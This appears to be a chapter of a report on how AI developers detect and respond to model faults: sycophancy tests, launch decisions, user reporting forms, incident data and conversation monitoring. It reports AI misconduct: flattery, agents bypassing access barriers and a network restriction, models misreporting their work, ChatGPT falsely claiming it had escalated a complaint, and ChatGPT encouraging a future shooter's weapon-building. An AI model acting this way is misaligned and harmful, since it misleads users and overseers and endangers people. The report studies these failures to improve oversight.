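Public complaints revealed indiscriminate praise that had not shown up in the ratings. Each rating covers one answer, and a single answer that calls somebody's idea brilliant can seem pleasant enough. People who compared several answers, or who deliberately proposed something silly, could see that the praise did not depend on the idea.

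Some people suspected that OpenAI had made ChatGPT flattering on purpose, to keep people using it. Lambert disagrees, saying that staff who work on model behaviour at several companies aren't thinking about retention, and he attributes the episode to mistakes in training and testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT had become an important measure for the product team by April 2025. Both accounts could be right, because a company that chose between candidate models partly by how often users came back could select a flattering one without anyone intending it.

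### What OpenAI changed afterwards

The most urgent job was to build a release test for sycophancy. Three months later, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 reported that GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the new default model scored 0.052 (lower is better) on a fixed set of messages likely to draw out flattery. In early A/B tests, the new model gave sycophantic answers 69% less often to free users and 75% less often to paying users than GPT-4o did.

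OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward while training GPT-5. This was a fix, whereas the changed system prompt had only contained the problem. But if OpenAI used the same grader for training and testing, it could have missed subtler flattery both times.

OpenAI promised several other changes in its account of the episode. Later documents show what happened to some of them:

- OpenAI said that behaviour problems such as deception and unreliability could block a launch, even if the only evidence was qualitative. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes new alignment tests that could stop a model before most staff were allowed to use it as a coding agent. The company also shelved a later model because of its behaviour. Both examples rely on formal tests, so they don't show that testers' impressions alone could now stop a launch.
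- It planned to add an "alpha" phase for some updates, in which volunteers would try the model and give direct feedback. The live results it published for GPT-5 came from ordinary A/B tests, which don't show whether it ever ran such a phase.
- It promised to give more weight to spot checks. This is almost impossible to verify from outside, because system cards mostly report scores and seldom say which staff disagreed or who won the argument.
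- It promised better offline tests and A/B tests, and here there is plenty of evidence. Besides measuring sycophancy, OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts in 2025 and added a test of emotional reliance, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*. By GPT-6 Astra, it was using simulated users to hold long conversations about mental health and grading every reply.
- It said it would check more closely whether models follow the Model Spec. The tests of GPT-6 Astra for users under 18 do this for six kinds of content, including eating disorders and emotional reliance.
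- It promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. The addendum compares an update to GPT-5 launched on 3 October 2025 with the version from 15 August, so OpenAI documented at least one change to a model already in use.

The promise about qualitative evidence is the most important because it addresses the decision that went wrong in April. A new sycophancy test would catch another HH, but not a fault that experts notice before anybody has written a test for it.

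The commercial pressure also continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. Staff who wanted to hold back a popular update would have had to argue against that target.

### Sycophancy after the rollback

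A 2026 study in *Science*, summarised by Business Standard, suggests that sycophancy extends well beyond one bad update. The 11 AI models examined endorsed a user's position 49% more often than a person would. The study, which had 2,405 participants, also found that sycophantic answers could leave people more convinced that they were right and less willing to take responsibility or settle a disagreement.

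This is consistent with OpenAI's figures for GPT-5, because OpenAI compared its new model with GPT-4o, while the *Science* study compared models with people. A company could cut sycophancy by two thirds and still have a chatbot that agrees too readily.

A study in *Nature* tested five models that researchers had trained to sound warmer and friendlier. According to Business Standard, these models did worse on several tasks, including medical knowledge, and were more likely to endorse false beliefs. OpenAI says that some testers in its April 2025 review were more concerned about tone and style, as though that were separate from the safety problem. If making a model friendlier can also make it less accurate, a tester who reports a strange change in tone gives the company good reason to check the facts in the model's answers.

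A lawsuit filed in October 2026 illustrates the possible harm. The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer who died, allege that ChatGPT encouraged her to reduce her epilepsy medication and reassured her as her symptoms got worse. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it involved an older version of ChatGPT. The court has not yet decided what part the chatbot played in her death.

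### The release that OpenAI stopped

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The Wall Street Journal broke the story, and other outlets repeated its details. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what work it had done.

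OpenAI designed the model to carry out long tasks with little supervision. In tests, it sometimes went ahead without asking permission or turned to outside tools when that was unsafe. It had also become better at finishing difficult work instead of giving up early. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports Jain's view that these qualities are hard to balance, since an agent that pushes through obstacles may also push through ones put there on purpose.

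The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that GPT-6.1 did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but does not identify them. The system card for GPT-6 Astra shows how such tests can work. One measures how often an agent doing office work looks for a way around a barrier such as an "access denied" message. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. Another measures how often a model misrepresents what it did during a coding task.

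OpenAI's decision to stop the release of GPT-6.1 was the opposite of its decision on HH in April 2025, but it was also easier. Formal tests of GPT-6.1 had found a decline, so the safety team could point to results. HH's test results were good, and the objection to it came from people's impressions. The GPT-6.1 decision shows that a failed behaviour test can now stop a release at OpenAI. This is a change from early 2025, when the company mostly used its deception tests to track progress.

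The timing may have helped the safety team too. Days earlier, OpenAI had paused some work on its most capable models after an agent bypassed a network restriction during training. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* notes that this was a different model. Even so, releasing an agent known to exceed its instructions would have been hard to defend that week.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes it as the company's most capable model for complex professional work. According to OpenAI's system card, quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work.

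That sounds a lot like one of the reasons for shelving GPT-6.1. OpenAI may have reduced the fault to an acceptable level, or it may have accepted a fault it would have rejected in September. An outsider would need GPT-6.1's scores on the same tests and the score OpenAI required to tell which. GPT-6.2 also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and thezvi argues that results no better than the previous model's therefore mean OpenAI is losing ground.

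### Meta's plan to automate risk reviews

Teams of reviewers at Meta used to assess nearly every new feature on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp for risks to privacy, risks to children and the spread of harmful content. NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (2025) reported, based on internal documents, that the company would soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments.

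Under Meta's plan, a product team fills in a questionnaire about its project and gets an "instant decision" from an AI system. The decision identifies risks and sets requirements the team must meet before launch, according to TipRanks' *Meta plans to automate many of product risk assessments*. According to the documents, Meta was considering automating risk assessments even in sensitive areas such as AI safety and risks to young people.

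Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and would still use human expertise for "novel and complex issues". The Decoder's *Meta plans to automate 90% of its internal risk and data protection* reports that Meta also said products in the European Union would go through a separate process. Since 2012, an agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission has required Meta to review product updates for privacy. TechRepublic's *Meta's Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, 'Creating Higher Risks' Says Former Exec* quotes the company as saying it has invested over $8 billion in its privacy programme.

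The plan is defensible because most product changes are small, and a person who has to approve hundreds of them may stop reading carefully. Automating approval of the small ones could leave reviewers more time for the rest. One person NPR interviewed said that companies need more AI to move fast without losing quality, but that people should check the systems.

This only works if someone can recognise which changes are low-risk, and the questionnaire relies on what the product team already knows. OpenAI expected its April 2025 update to be "fairly subtle" and did not announce it beforehand. A team filling in a form about HH would probably have described a routine improvement with good test scores and satisfied users. The system might have approved it immediately, in which case no expert would have talked to the model at length and become uneasy about it.

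Meta could measure this danger by having people review a random sample of the changes that the system approves, without telling them its decision. If they found serious risks in even a few, the company would know it was automating too many decisions. The 90% figure is an upper limit from a 2025 plan, so it doesn't show how many reviews Meta later automated or how many risks the system missed.

### What to do when staff and test results disagree

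Letting any expert veto a release would block sound updates as well as faulty ones. Lambert points out that models often seem odd and that it can be very hard to say what is wrong with one. Suppose a company prepares 20 updates a year, and two have a serious fault that the tests miss. Its experts feel uneasy about both of those and about six of the 18 sound ones. If every objection blocks a launch, the company stops both faulty updates but also holds back six sound ones.

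Blocking the six sound updates keeps users on the older model, which has faults of its own. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, some people complained that it was colder and that they had lost a friend. If OpenAI's testers had vetoed the launch for these reasons, users would have kept the more sycophantic GPT-4o for longer.

Ignoring vague objections is also a mistake, as it was in April 2025. A better rule is to delay the launch for a short, fixed period after an objection while the company finds out what is behind it. If that period were two days, the eight objections in the example would delay launches by a total of 16 days over the year.

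The company should decide in advance which results block a release outright. These would include failing a safety test and doing clearly worse than the current model on a behaviour such as honesty. It also needs a minimum standard that doesn't depend on the current model, because HH might have looked only slightly worse than GG, which was itself too flattering.

To delay a launch, a reviewer would write down what seems wrong and attach a few conversations that show it. Someone else would then turn the complaint into a quick test. For HH, they could have given the model 50 bad business plans and mistaken beliefs and counted how often it praised them. The launch would stop if the test confirmed the fault, and could go ahead if the reviewer couldn't produce a single example after two days of trying.

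One named person should have to answer a reviewer's objection in writing. That person needs the authority to postpone the release and shouldn't be responsible for a target such as the number of daily users. They could answer by running new tests or reading more conversations, but not by citing favourable user ratings if the company trained the model on the same kind of ratings. A reviewer who still disagrees should be able to appeal once to a more senior person.

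The company should keep a record of the objection, the examples, the answer and who made the decision. It should also write down in advance what would make it withdraw the model, such as a certain rate of flattering replies in the first week, so that staff don't have to negotiate the criteria while users are complaining. A month after launch, someone should record whether the reviewer was right. After a few dozen cases, the company would know how often its experts' unease predicts a real fault, and could lengthen or shorten the delay accordingly.

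## Collecting and interpreting user reports

After a model's release, users can report faults that the developer's tests and staff missed. They can rate an answer, flag it, write to the help centre or claim a bug bounty. Researchers who study a fault systematically can also send the developer a technical report. Some channels give the developer far more information than others, and different people read them, so whether a complaint is investigated or only counted may depend on the channel it came through.

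### What each channel tells the developer

A developer can learn from a thumbs-down only that someone disliked an answer. If the man on warfarin gave one to the ibuprofen advice, the company wouldn't know whether he found it dangerous, rude or too long. A company with millions of ratings can use them as statistics or as a training signal (as OpenAI did for its April 2025 update), but it can't treat each one as a complaint.

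A user who flags a response also gives a reason, usually chosen from a short list. The company can use the reason to send self-harm flags to one team and spam flags to another. A list that covers violence, sexual content and self-harm has no obvious place for a drug interaction. If the man's daughter, the nurse, picks "other", her flag may wait in a queue with minor complaints.

A help-centre message can describe what happened after the conversation ended. The nurse could write that her father took the tablets for four days and then had a nosebleed that wouldn't stop. Software that scans conversations couldn't detect this unless he later told the chatbot. But support staff answer many questions about payments, passwords and settings, and may not know which team handles dangerous medical advice. Her message may also arrive without the conversation, which is in her father's account.

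Bug bounties attract people who know how to demonstrate a fault. A good submission lists the steps for reproducing the fault. Security engineers read the submissions, often after a company such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd has checked them. According to *FLARE-AI*, AI bounty programmes frequently exclude harmful content and misuse and send those complaints elsewhere. Some programmes accept only invited researchers.

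A researcher's flaw report can contain evidence that no single user has. A researcher could ask a model the warfarin question 500 times, varying the drug and the length of the conversation, and report that 60 of the answers were dangerous. She could also test other companies' models. If three of them share the fault, she has to find out where each company accepts reports.

### Twelve reporting systems compared

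The FLARE-AI team compared 12 systems for reporting AI faults. Some are run by developers, and the rest come from security organisations, public databases and the OECD. The OECD entry is a proposed framework for governments, not a public form. The table shows the four developer forms and, for comparison, the AI Incident Database.

| Form | What it accepts | Required fields | Allows anonymous reports | Has a process for sharing reports | Has a route to publication |
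|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Vulnerabilities | 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google's AI bug bounty | Vulnerabilities | 8–9 | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | Vulnerabilities | 4 | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI's "Report Content" | Safety incidents | 6–9 | No | No | No |
| AI Incident Database | Hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents | 7 | Yes | No | Yes |

OpenAI's "Report Content" is the only developer form that suits the nurse's complaint, and the only one of the 12 systems that offers none of the three features in the right-hand columns. An ordinary user who reports dangerous advice from ChatGPT therefore gets a form that only OpenAI will see, without the rules about sharing and publication that cover a security researcher who reports a way to steal data from it. The team looked at these forms between July 2025 and January 2026, and the companies may have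 changed them since.

Under their written policies, three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports, eight have a process for sharing reports and nine have a route to publishing them. But the team found little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors, even when rival models could have the same fault.

Many of the AI researchers the team spoke to didn't know that OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels existed. Those who find a channel may still be unsure whether it covers their problem. Google, for example, defines four kinds of prompt attack, in which someone manipulates a model through the text it reads, but its bounty programme accepts only three.

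The forms also often omit details that developers need. They range from seven fields on OpenAI's Bugcrowd form to 53 at MITRE ATLAS, which documents attacks on AI systems. Developers told the team that they need to know the model, its version, the user's location and how the user reached the model, since the same model can run on a website, through a programming interface or inside another company's product. Of these details, most forms include only the model's name. Without the others, an engineer may test the wrong version and conclude that the fault doesn't exist.

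If a model generates sexual images of children, a user who saves one to attach to a report may be committing a crime. Only one of the 12 systems, the AI Incident Database, gives guidance on such material.

### A shared system for reporting flaws

In software security, companies have long invited outsiders to report flaws, with agreed rules for handling the reports. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) describes a proposal by researchers at Stanford, MIT and a dozen other institutions to do the same for AI. They want a standard report template, with good-faith rules that require researchers to protect users' privacy and do no harm. They also want developers to promise not to sue or ban people who follow those rules, because many companies' terms discourage outsiders from probing their models.

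The most ambitious part is a Disclosure Coordination Center, a public clearing house that would list known flaws and what developers have done about them. Shayne Longpre, one of the proposal's lead authors, told Stanford HAI that people now either email a flaw to the developer, "never to be seen again", or post it on social media, and that neither ensures that the flaw gets fixed. A public list would let the nurse check whether anyone had dealt with her complaint. Attackers could also use it to find flaws that developers hadn't yet fixed, so the centre would have to decide how long to keep each one private.

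Longpre and several of the same researchers later built FLARE-AI, a free online form for reporting a fault in any general-purpose AI system. The first three questions are whether harm has already happened, whether someone could exploit the fault, and whether the case involves child sexual abuse material, and the answers determine which questions follow. Only six fields are required, so someone in a hurry can still file a report, but an expert can fill in up to 30. The form produces a file that other organisations' software can read, so one report can go to several developers and databases.

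FLARE-AI doesn't store reports by default, which makes it a poor target for attackers. It therefore doesn't provide the public list of flaws and repairs that the earlier proposal called for. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) say in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that the July 2026 demonstration could deliver reports to only a few organisations. The team tested early versions with security researchers, who used them to report flaws they had already found. It has not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs.

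### Why two reports can mean a thousand failures

Suppose a chatbot makes the warfarin mistake in 1,000 conversations. The advice sounds sensible, so only 10% of the users recognise that it is wrong, and 2% of those report it. The company receives two reports:

1,000 × 0.10 × 0.02 = 2

Now suppose the chatbot also insults 1,000 users for no reason. Nearly everyone notices an insult, so 90% recognise the failure, and 5% of those are annoyed enough to report it:

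1,000 × 0.90 × 0.05 = 45

The two failures are equally common, but the company receives more than 20 times as many reports of one as of the other. The number of reports depends on how often a failure happens, how easily people notice it, and how much they mind it. A manager who ranked problems by the number of complaints would put the insults above the drug mistake, even though the drug mistake could kill someone. If the drug mistake were five times as common, it would still produce only 10 reports and rank below the insults.

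A lack of user reports is also weak evidence that mistakes are rare. If each drug mistake independently has a 0.2% chance of producing a report, the chance that 1,000 of them produce none is 0.998^1,000, or about 13.5%.

Trends are just as hard to interpret. Reports of the drug mistake could double because the model got worse, because a newspaper warned readers about it, or because the company made the report button bigger. Reports could also fall after a bad repair, for example if engineers trained the model to explain its advice more fully and the explanations made the wrong advice more convincing.

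To estimate how many failures users don't report, a company can have experts read a random sample of conversations. Suppose pharmacists read 20,000 of the 2 million medical conversations in a month and find 10 dangerous drug mistakes. That suggests about 1,000 in total, so if two people complained, the company heard about one case in 500. The estimate is rough, because with only 10 cases the true total could plausibly be from about 500 to 1,800, but even 500 is far more than the number of complaints.

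The sample also helps with triage. Once the company knows that users rarely notice drug mistakes, it can investigate the first report of one immediately, but can wait for a dozen reports of a fault that everyone notices. A single confirmed report proves that a fault exists, and staff can then look for similar conversations.

### What Microsoft's incident records show

Chen and colleagues found in Microsoft's records that people reported a much larger share of incidents in the company's generative AI services than in its other cloud services. Users account for only part of that share because it also includes reports from Microsoft's own engineers, which the study doesn't separate from customers' reports.

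The company's monitors for AI services were also less varied. For every 100 incidents that monitors reported, there were about 26 different monitors in the AI services and 74 in the others. The AI monitors also raised more false alarms:

| | AI services | Other services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that people reported | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| Incidents that monitors reported | 61.7% | 86.3% |
| False alarms among people's reports | 6.6% | 4.8% |
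| False alarms among monitors' reports | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| Average time to mitigate, in the study's own units | 1.12 | 0.65 |

In Microsoft's AI services, people raised proportionally fewer false alarms than the monitoring software did, but in its other services they raised slightly more. It would therefore have been a mistake for Microsoft to dismiss complaints because its monitors showed nothing wrong, at least in the AI services.

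Engineers took about 72% longer on average to mitigate the AI incidents. (The paper also gives a ratio of 1.83, which doesn't match its averages.) They dealt with alerts from monitors faster than with reports from people, partly because alerts often link to a troubleshooting guide. But people may also report harder problems, so attaching a guide to every report might not close the gap. Low-severity incidents stayed open longest because engineers left them until later, which is reasonable only if the severity ratings are right.

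Bugs in code caused far more of the serious AI incidents than code changes resolved. Of these incidents, 19.7% ended without anyone intervening, and a customer or partner ended another 10.0%, for example by rewording a prompt or switching to a more stable model at engineers' suggestion. This can be good advice when a customer has misused the service. But the company can then close the incident without changing the model, and the next customer who words a question the same way may get the same bad answer.

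Poor answers made up 10.7% of the serious incidents. Another 3.8% involved faulty content filters, which either let harmful material through or blocked harmless requests. Chen and colleagues note that poor output is hard to diagnose because the cause could be a worn-out chip, a wrong setting, a bug or the way the customer used the service. A user who reports gibberish can't be expected to know which of these caused it.

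The data end in February 2024, before OpenAI released GPT-4o, and mostly concern reliability. They also include only detected incidents. If Microsoft had logged 1,000 AI incidents and better monitors then found another 1,000 that nobody had noticed, the share reported by people would fall from 38.3% to about 19%, even though the number they reported hadn't changed. A falling share today could therefore mean that monitoring has improved, that users are reporting less, or both.

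### Allan Brooks and the escalation that never happened

Sometimes a user recognises a problem and reports it repeatedly without success. Allan Brooks, who runs a small business in Canada, spent about 300 hours talking to ChatGPT in 2025. It convinced him that he had discovered a powerful mathematical formula and that the world's technological infrastructure was in danger. He had no history of mental illness. After about three weeks, Google's Gemini chatbot helped him see that none of it was true.

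Brooks then confronted ChatGPT, which replied that it was going to "escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI" (Nolan, 2025, *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation shows how quickly*). It later claimed that it had submitted several critical flags and that the conversation was awaiting human review as a serious incident, but none of this had happened. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who studied the whole conversation, found the claims so convincing that he asked OpenAI whether ChatGPT could now report itself. OpenAI said it could not.

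Brooks also contacted OpenAI's support team several times, describing the psychological harm and including excerpts from the conversation. According to Adler, the replies were mostly generic or irrelevant, such as advice on personalisation settings, and nobody passed the case to the Trust & Safety team, which handles dangerous uses of the product. OpenAI didn't address these claims in the statement Nolan quotes. The company said that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress, including by directing them to professional help and encouraging breaks during long sessions.

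Those changes may make another case like this less likely, but they concern the chatbot's behaviour, not how support staff handle complaints. They also don't show that Brooks's messages led to any change, since his case had received wide press coverage by then.

A false acknowledgement can do more harm than no acknowledgement. Someone who believes that a safety team is reading the conversation has little reason to write to the help centre, and may stop looking for help elsewhere. Brooks did write, but others might not. The company's figures would also be wrong if support staff filed his messages under personalisation, because a later count of complaints about delusions would miss them.

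### The complaint in Kentucky's lawsuit

In January 2026, Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character Technologies, whose Character.AI service lets people talk to chatbots that play characters. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* also names the company's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, as defendants. Many of the allegations were blacked out until October, when Coleman filed a full version. *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* (Horwitz, 2026) describes the state's claim that the chatbots sometimes advised people to harm or kill themselves.

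The filing includes an email that a user sent to Character.AI's help centre in March 2025. The user reported that a chatbot had turned aggressive, mocked them as a child with a mental illness and told them to throw themselves off a bridge. Reuters, which saw the filing, doesn't say whether anyone at the company read the email, replied to it or changed the chatbot, so the email doesn't show that Character.AI ignored the complaint.

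Other claims in the lawsuit also remain allegations. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* describes an allegation that a girl mentioned more than 50 times that she intended to kill herself. According to the state, nobody notified her parents and the service did not try to connect her with professional help. Reuters notes that it is unclear how the chats Kentucky quotes came about. This matters because a reply that an investigator deliberately provoked is different evidence from the same reply that a child came across by accident.

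Character.AI did not immediately respond to Reuters's request for comment on the full filing. When the state first sued, the company told the Kentucky Lantern (*Kentucky AG’s lawsuit says AI company ‘preys’ on youth*, 2026) that its users' safety was its highest priority and that it had gone "much further than the law requires" by barring under-18s in the United States from open-ended chats. It also said it was disappointed that Coleman had sued after months of regular communication with the company.

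Character.AI's restriction on under-18s is a substantial change, and came after the March 2025 email. But by then several states were also investigating the company, and it faced a lawsuit over the death of a 14-year-old boy, which it settled in January 2026. Only the company's records could show whether complaints to the help centre influenced the decision.

Those records may soon have a new owner, because Character Technologies is in bankruptcy proceedings. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) announced that 40 attorneys general had asked for protections for children and consumers in any sale. They are concerned that a buyer could reverse the limits on children's use, which are voluntary. They also want to protect the private conversations the company holds, some of which involve children. If a buyer deleted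 old complaints along with those conversations, the record of what users had reported would be lost, so the terms of a sale should cover both the complaints and the conversations.

### What to ask for, and what to send back

People who report faults want a short form, but the staff who receive the reports want detail. The FLARE-AI team heard both preferences when it consulted 49 experts. The product can best satisfy both groups by filling in most of the form itself. If the nurse's father taps "report" under the ibuprofen advice, the software can fill in the model, version, time, country and whether he is using the app or the website. With his permission, it can also attach the whole conversation, including the mention of warfarin.

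The form then needs to ask him only what the software can't know:

- What went wrong, in his own words, and what he expected instead.
- Whether anyone has already come to harm, and whether anyone is in danger now.
- How serious it is for the person affected, and whether many others could face the same problem. FLARE-AI asks about these separately, because a fault that seems minor in one conversation can do a lot of damage across millions.
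- Whether he has told anyone else or made the problem public. Companies use this to decide how urgently to act, but in the FLARE-AI survey only Google and CERT, a security coordination centre, asked for it.
- How to contact him, if he agrees.

Every question on the report form should allow "I don't know", since otherwise people will guess. The form should also be available to people without an account, because the person reporting, such as a nurse, may not be the one who had the conversation. Before accepting any files, the form should display a notice not to upload sexual images of children, with directions to the authorities that handle such material.

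An acknowledgement should give the reporter enough information to follow up. An automatic email to the nurse could say: "We received your report about ibuprofen and warfarin on 4 May. Its number is 2817. A member of our medical safety team will read it by 6 May. If your father has taken ibuprofen, please call his doctor or pharmacist now. You can reply to this email with more information." The email should not claim that anyone has read the report until someone has. The person who reads it should then write to the nurse to explain what they decided, even if the company doesn't consider the problem a fault.

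The reference number should come from the incident log, so that the company can't send one without creating an entry. The chatbot should never invent an acknowledgement. If it can't report a conversation, it should say so and link to the form. If it can, it should give the user a reference number only after the log returns one.

Companies can test their reporting channels before users need them. Staff can ask the chatbot to report itself and check whether its answer is true. They can also send the help centre 50 invented complaints, worded as frightened or confused people would write them, and record how many reach the safety team and how long they take. If a message like Brooks's gets a reply with advice on personalisation settings, the company has found a fault to fix in its support process.

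## Monitoring conversations and reviewing what is flagged

A person planning an attack won't report themselves to the developer, and a person in a suicidal crisis may be unable to fill in a form. Automated monitoring can flag both, but somebody still has to read the conversation and decide whether to ignore it, close the account, offer help or call the police. OpenAI's decision about one account in June 2025 has since led to an apology, a confrontation with the Canadian government and a series of lawsuits.

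### From a flag to a ban or a police referral

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) sets out how the company deals with violent content in ChatGPT. Its detection software includes classifiers, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. A flagged case can then go through these steps:

1. A trained reviewer reads the flagged passage, the conversation around it and any relevant pattern in the user's behaviour. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, give it a low priority, find a violation or escalate the case.
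2. If the violation is serious enough, OpenAI bans the user and tries to close any other accounts that the person has. The user can appeal.
3. If there are signs of serious harm outside the chat, staff investigate further and rate the risk against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.
4. If the investigation points to an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI notifies the police.

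Most cases that end in a ban go no further, so nobody except OpenAI and the user knows about them.

TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’* reports that in 2025 OpenAI sent threats against others to a small team of reviewers, but responded to signs of suicidal thinking by offering safety resources. ChatGPT gives users crisis-line numbers and encourages them to contact someone they trust.

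In October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically, without waiting for a reviewer, when the user seems fixated on violence, and that the company may temporarily suspend an account after several such endings (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*).

Images of child sexual abuse are far easier to act on than threats, because when a file matches a known illegal image, nobody has to work out what the user intends. A detailed story about a shooting could come from a novelist, a frightened pupil or a future gunman, and the text may be much the same in all three cases. OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child sexual abuse material in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency* page.

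### How a queue outgrows its reviewers

Very few conversations about violence come from people who will commit it, so false alarms can swamp the real cases, as they can in tests for rare failures. Suppose people have 100 million conversations with a chatbot in a week, and 100 of them are truly dangerous. The classifier has a recall of 90%, meaning that it flags 90% of the dangerous conversations. Its false-positive rate, the share of harmless conversations that it flags by mistake, is 0.1%. The week's flags are then:

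dangerous: 100 × 0.90 = 90

harmless: 99,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 100,000

Only about one flag in 1,100 is real. If 50 reviewers each handle 500 conversations a week (less than five minutes for each), they clear 25,000 a week, and the backlog grows by about 75,000 a week. After four weeks the backlog is 300,000, and a conversation flagged that day will wait 12 weeks if the reviewers work in the order the flags arrived, which is too late for a warning about an attack planned for the following weekend.

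The company could set a stricter threshold so that the software flags only the highest-scoring conversations. Suppose this lowers recall to 60% and the false-positive rate to 0.01%.

| | Sensitive threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations flagged per week | about 100,090 | about 10,060 |
| Dangerous conversations flagged | 90 | 60 |
| Dangerous conversations missed | 10 | 40 |
| Flags for each dangerous conversation | about 1,100 | about 170 |
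| Dangerous conversations that 50 reviewers reach in a week | about 22 | 60 |

With only 50 reviewers, the strict threshold works better than the sensitive one, even though it misses 40 dangerous conversations. Under the sensitive threshold, reviewers get through only a quarter of the flags, so they see about a quarter of the 90 dangerous conversations flagged, and effective recall falls from 90% to about 22%.

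The company can do better than either by keeping the sensitive threshold and sorting the queue by score. Reviewers would read the 10,060 highest-scoring conversations first and spend the rest of the week on the next 15,000, which should include a few more dangerous ones. Reading everything would take about 200 reviewers.

A strict threshold also makes failures harder to notice. A manager can hardly overlook a backlog of 300,000, but the 40 missed conversations never enter the queue. Random sampling works for common mistakes such as bad drug advice, but it is impractical here because staff would have to read about 2.5 million unflagged conversations to find one of the 40. Reading conversations that scored just below the strict threshold is much more productive. In this example, about 90,000 harmless and 30 dangerous conversations fall between the two thresholds, so staff would find roughly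 one dangerous conversation for every 3,000 they read.

Real systems also have to look beyond single conversations. OpenAI acknowledges that a message can seem harmless until someone sees it as part of a pattern across a long chat or several chats. Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse* reports that the company has also admitted ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken as a conversation goes on, so long chats need the closest monitoring.

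OpenAI's April 2026 account gives no figures for flags, reviewers or waiting times, so an outsider can't repeat this calculation for ChatGPT.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. OpenAI's software flagged the account and sent it to human reviewers. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that about a dozen employees discussed what to do. Some thought she might carry out real violence and urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police.

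The managers decided against it. OpenAI's rule at the time required a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others", and the company said her messages did not meet that standard. OpenAI banned the account and told nobody outside the company.

Van Rootselaar went on using ChatGPT. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026), based partly on material from her chat history, describes repeated conversations about firearms until February 2026. In September 2025 she uploaded a photograph of a large-capacity magazine she had 3D-printed, with her name along the side, and ChatGPT called it "super cute". When the magazine later malfunctioned, the chatbot offered to help her choose a better part. She also discussed explosives, suicide and fantasies of mass shootings, and in one of these conversations the chatbot estimated how many people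 an attacker might hit.

On 10 February 2026 she killed her mother and her 11-year-old brother at home, then five children and an educator at the local secondary school, and finally herself. About 25 other people were injured.

OpenAI contacted the police after the attack. It discovered that she had a second account only when her name became public, and then passed that account on to the police. The public learned of the June decision from the Journal 11 days after the shooting. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that the company confirmed it had detected and banned her without referring her to the police.

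In June, the monitoring software found the account and several of the reviewers who read it recognised the danger, so a more sensitive classifier would not have changed the decision made then. The later failure was in a separate system that OpenAI used to spot banned users who open new accounts, which didn't spot her. The ban therefore did little to contain the risk, because it closed one account but left her free to open another without reviewers knowing about the first.

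Who overruled the worried employees is now disputed in court. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reports the claim that OpenAI's global affairs team, led by the political strategist Chris Lehane, blocked recommendations to alert the police. OpenAI denies this. If the claim is true, people responsible for the company's public image could veto a safety decision.

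Nobody can be sure that a referral would have prevented the shooting. According to Israel National News' *OpenAI employees warned about Canada shooting suspect months ago*, local police had already visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed firearms. Officers with that history might have taken a message from OpenAI very seriously, but their earlier interventions had not had lasting success.

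### What OpenAI had changed and what it promised

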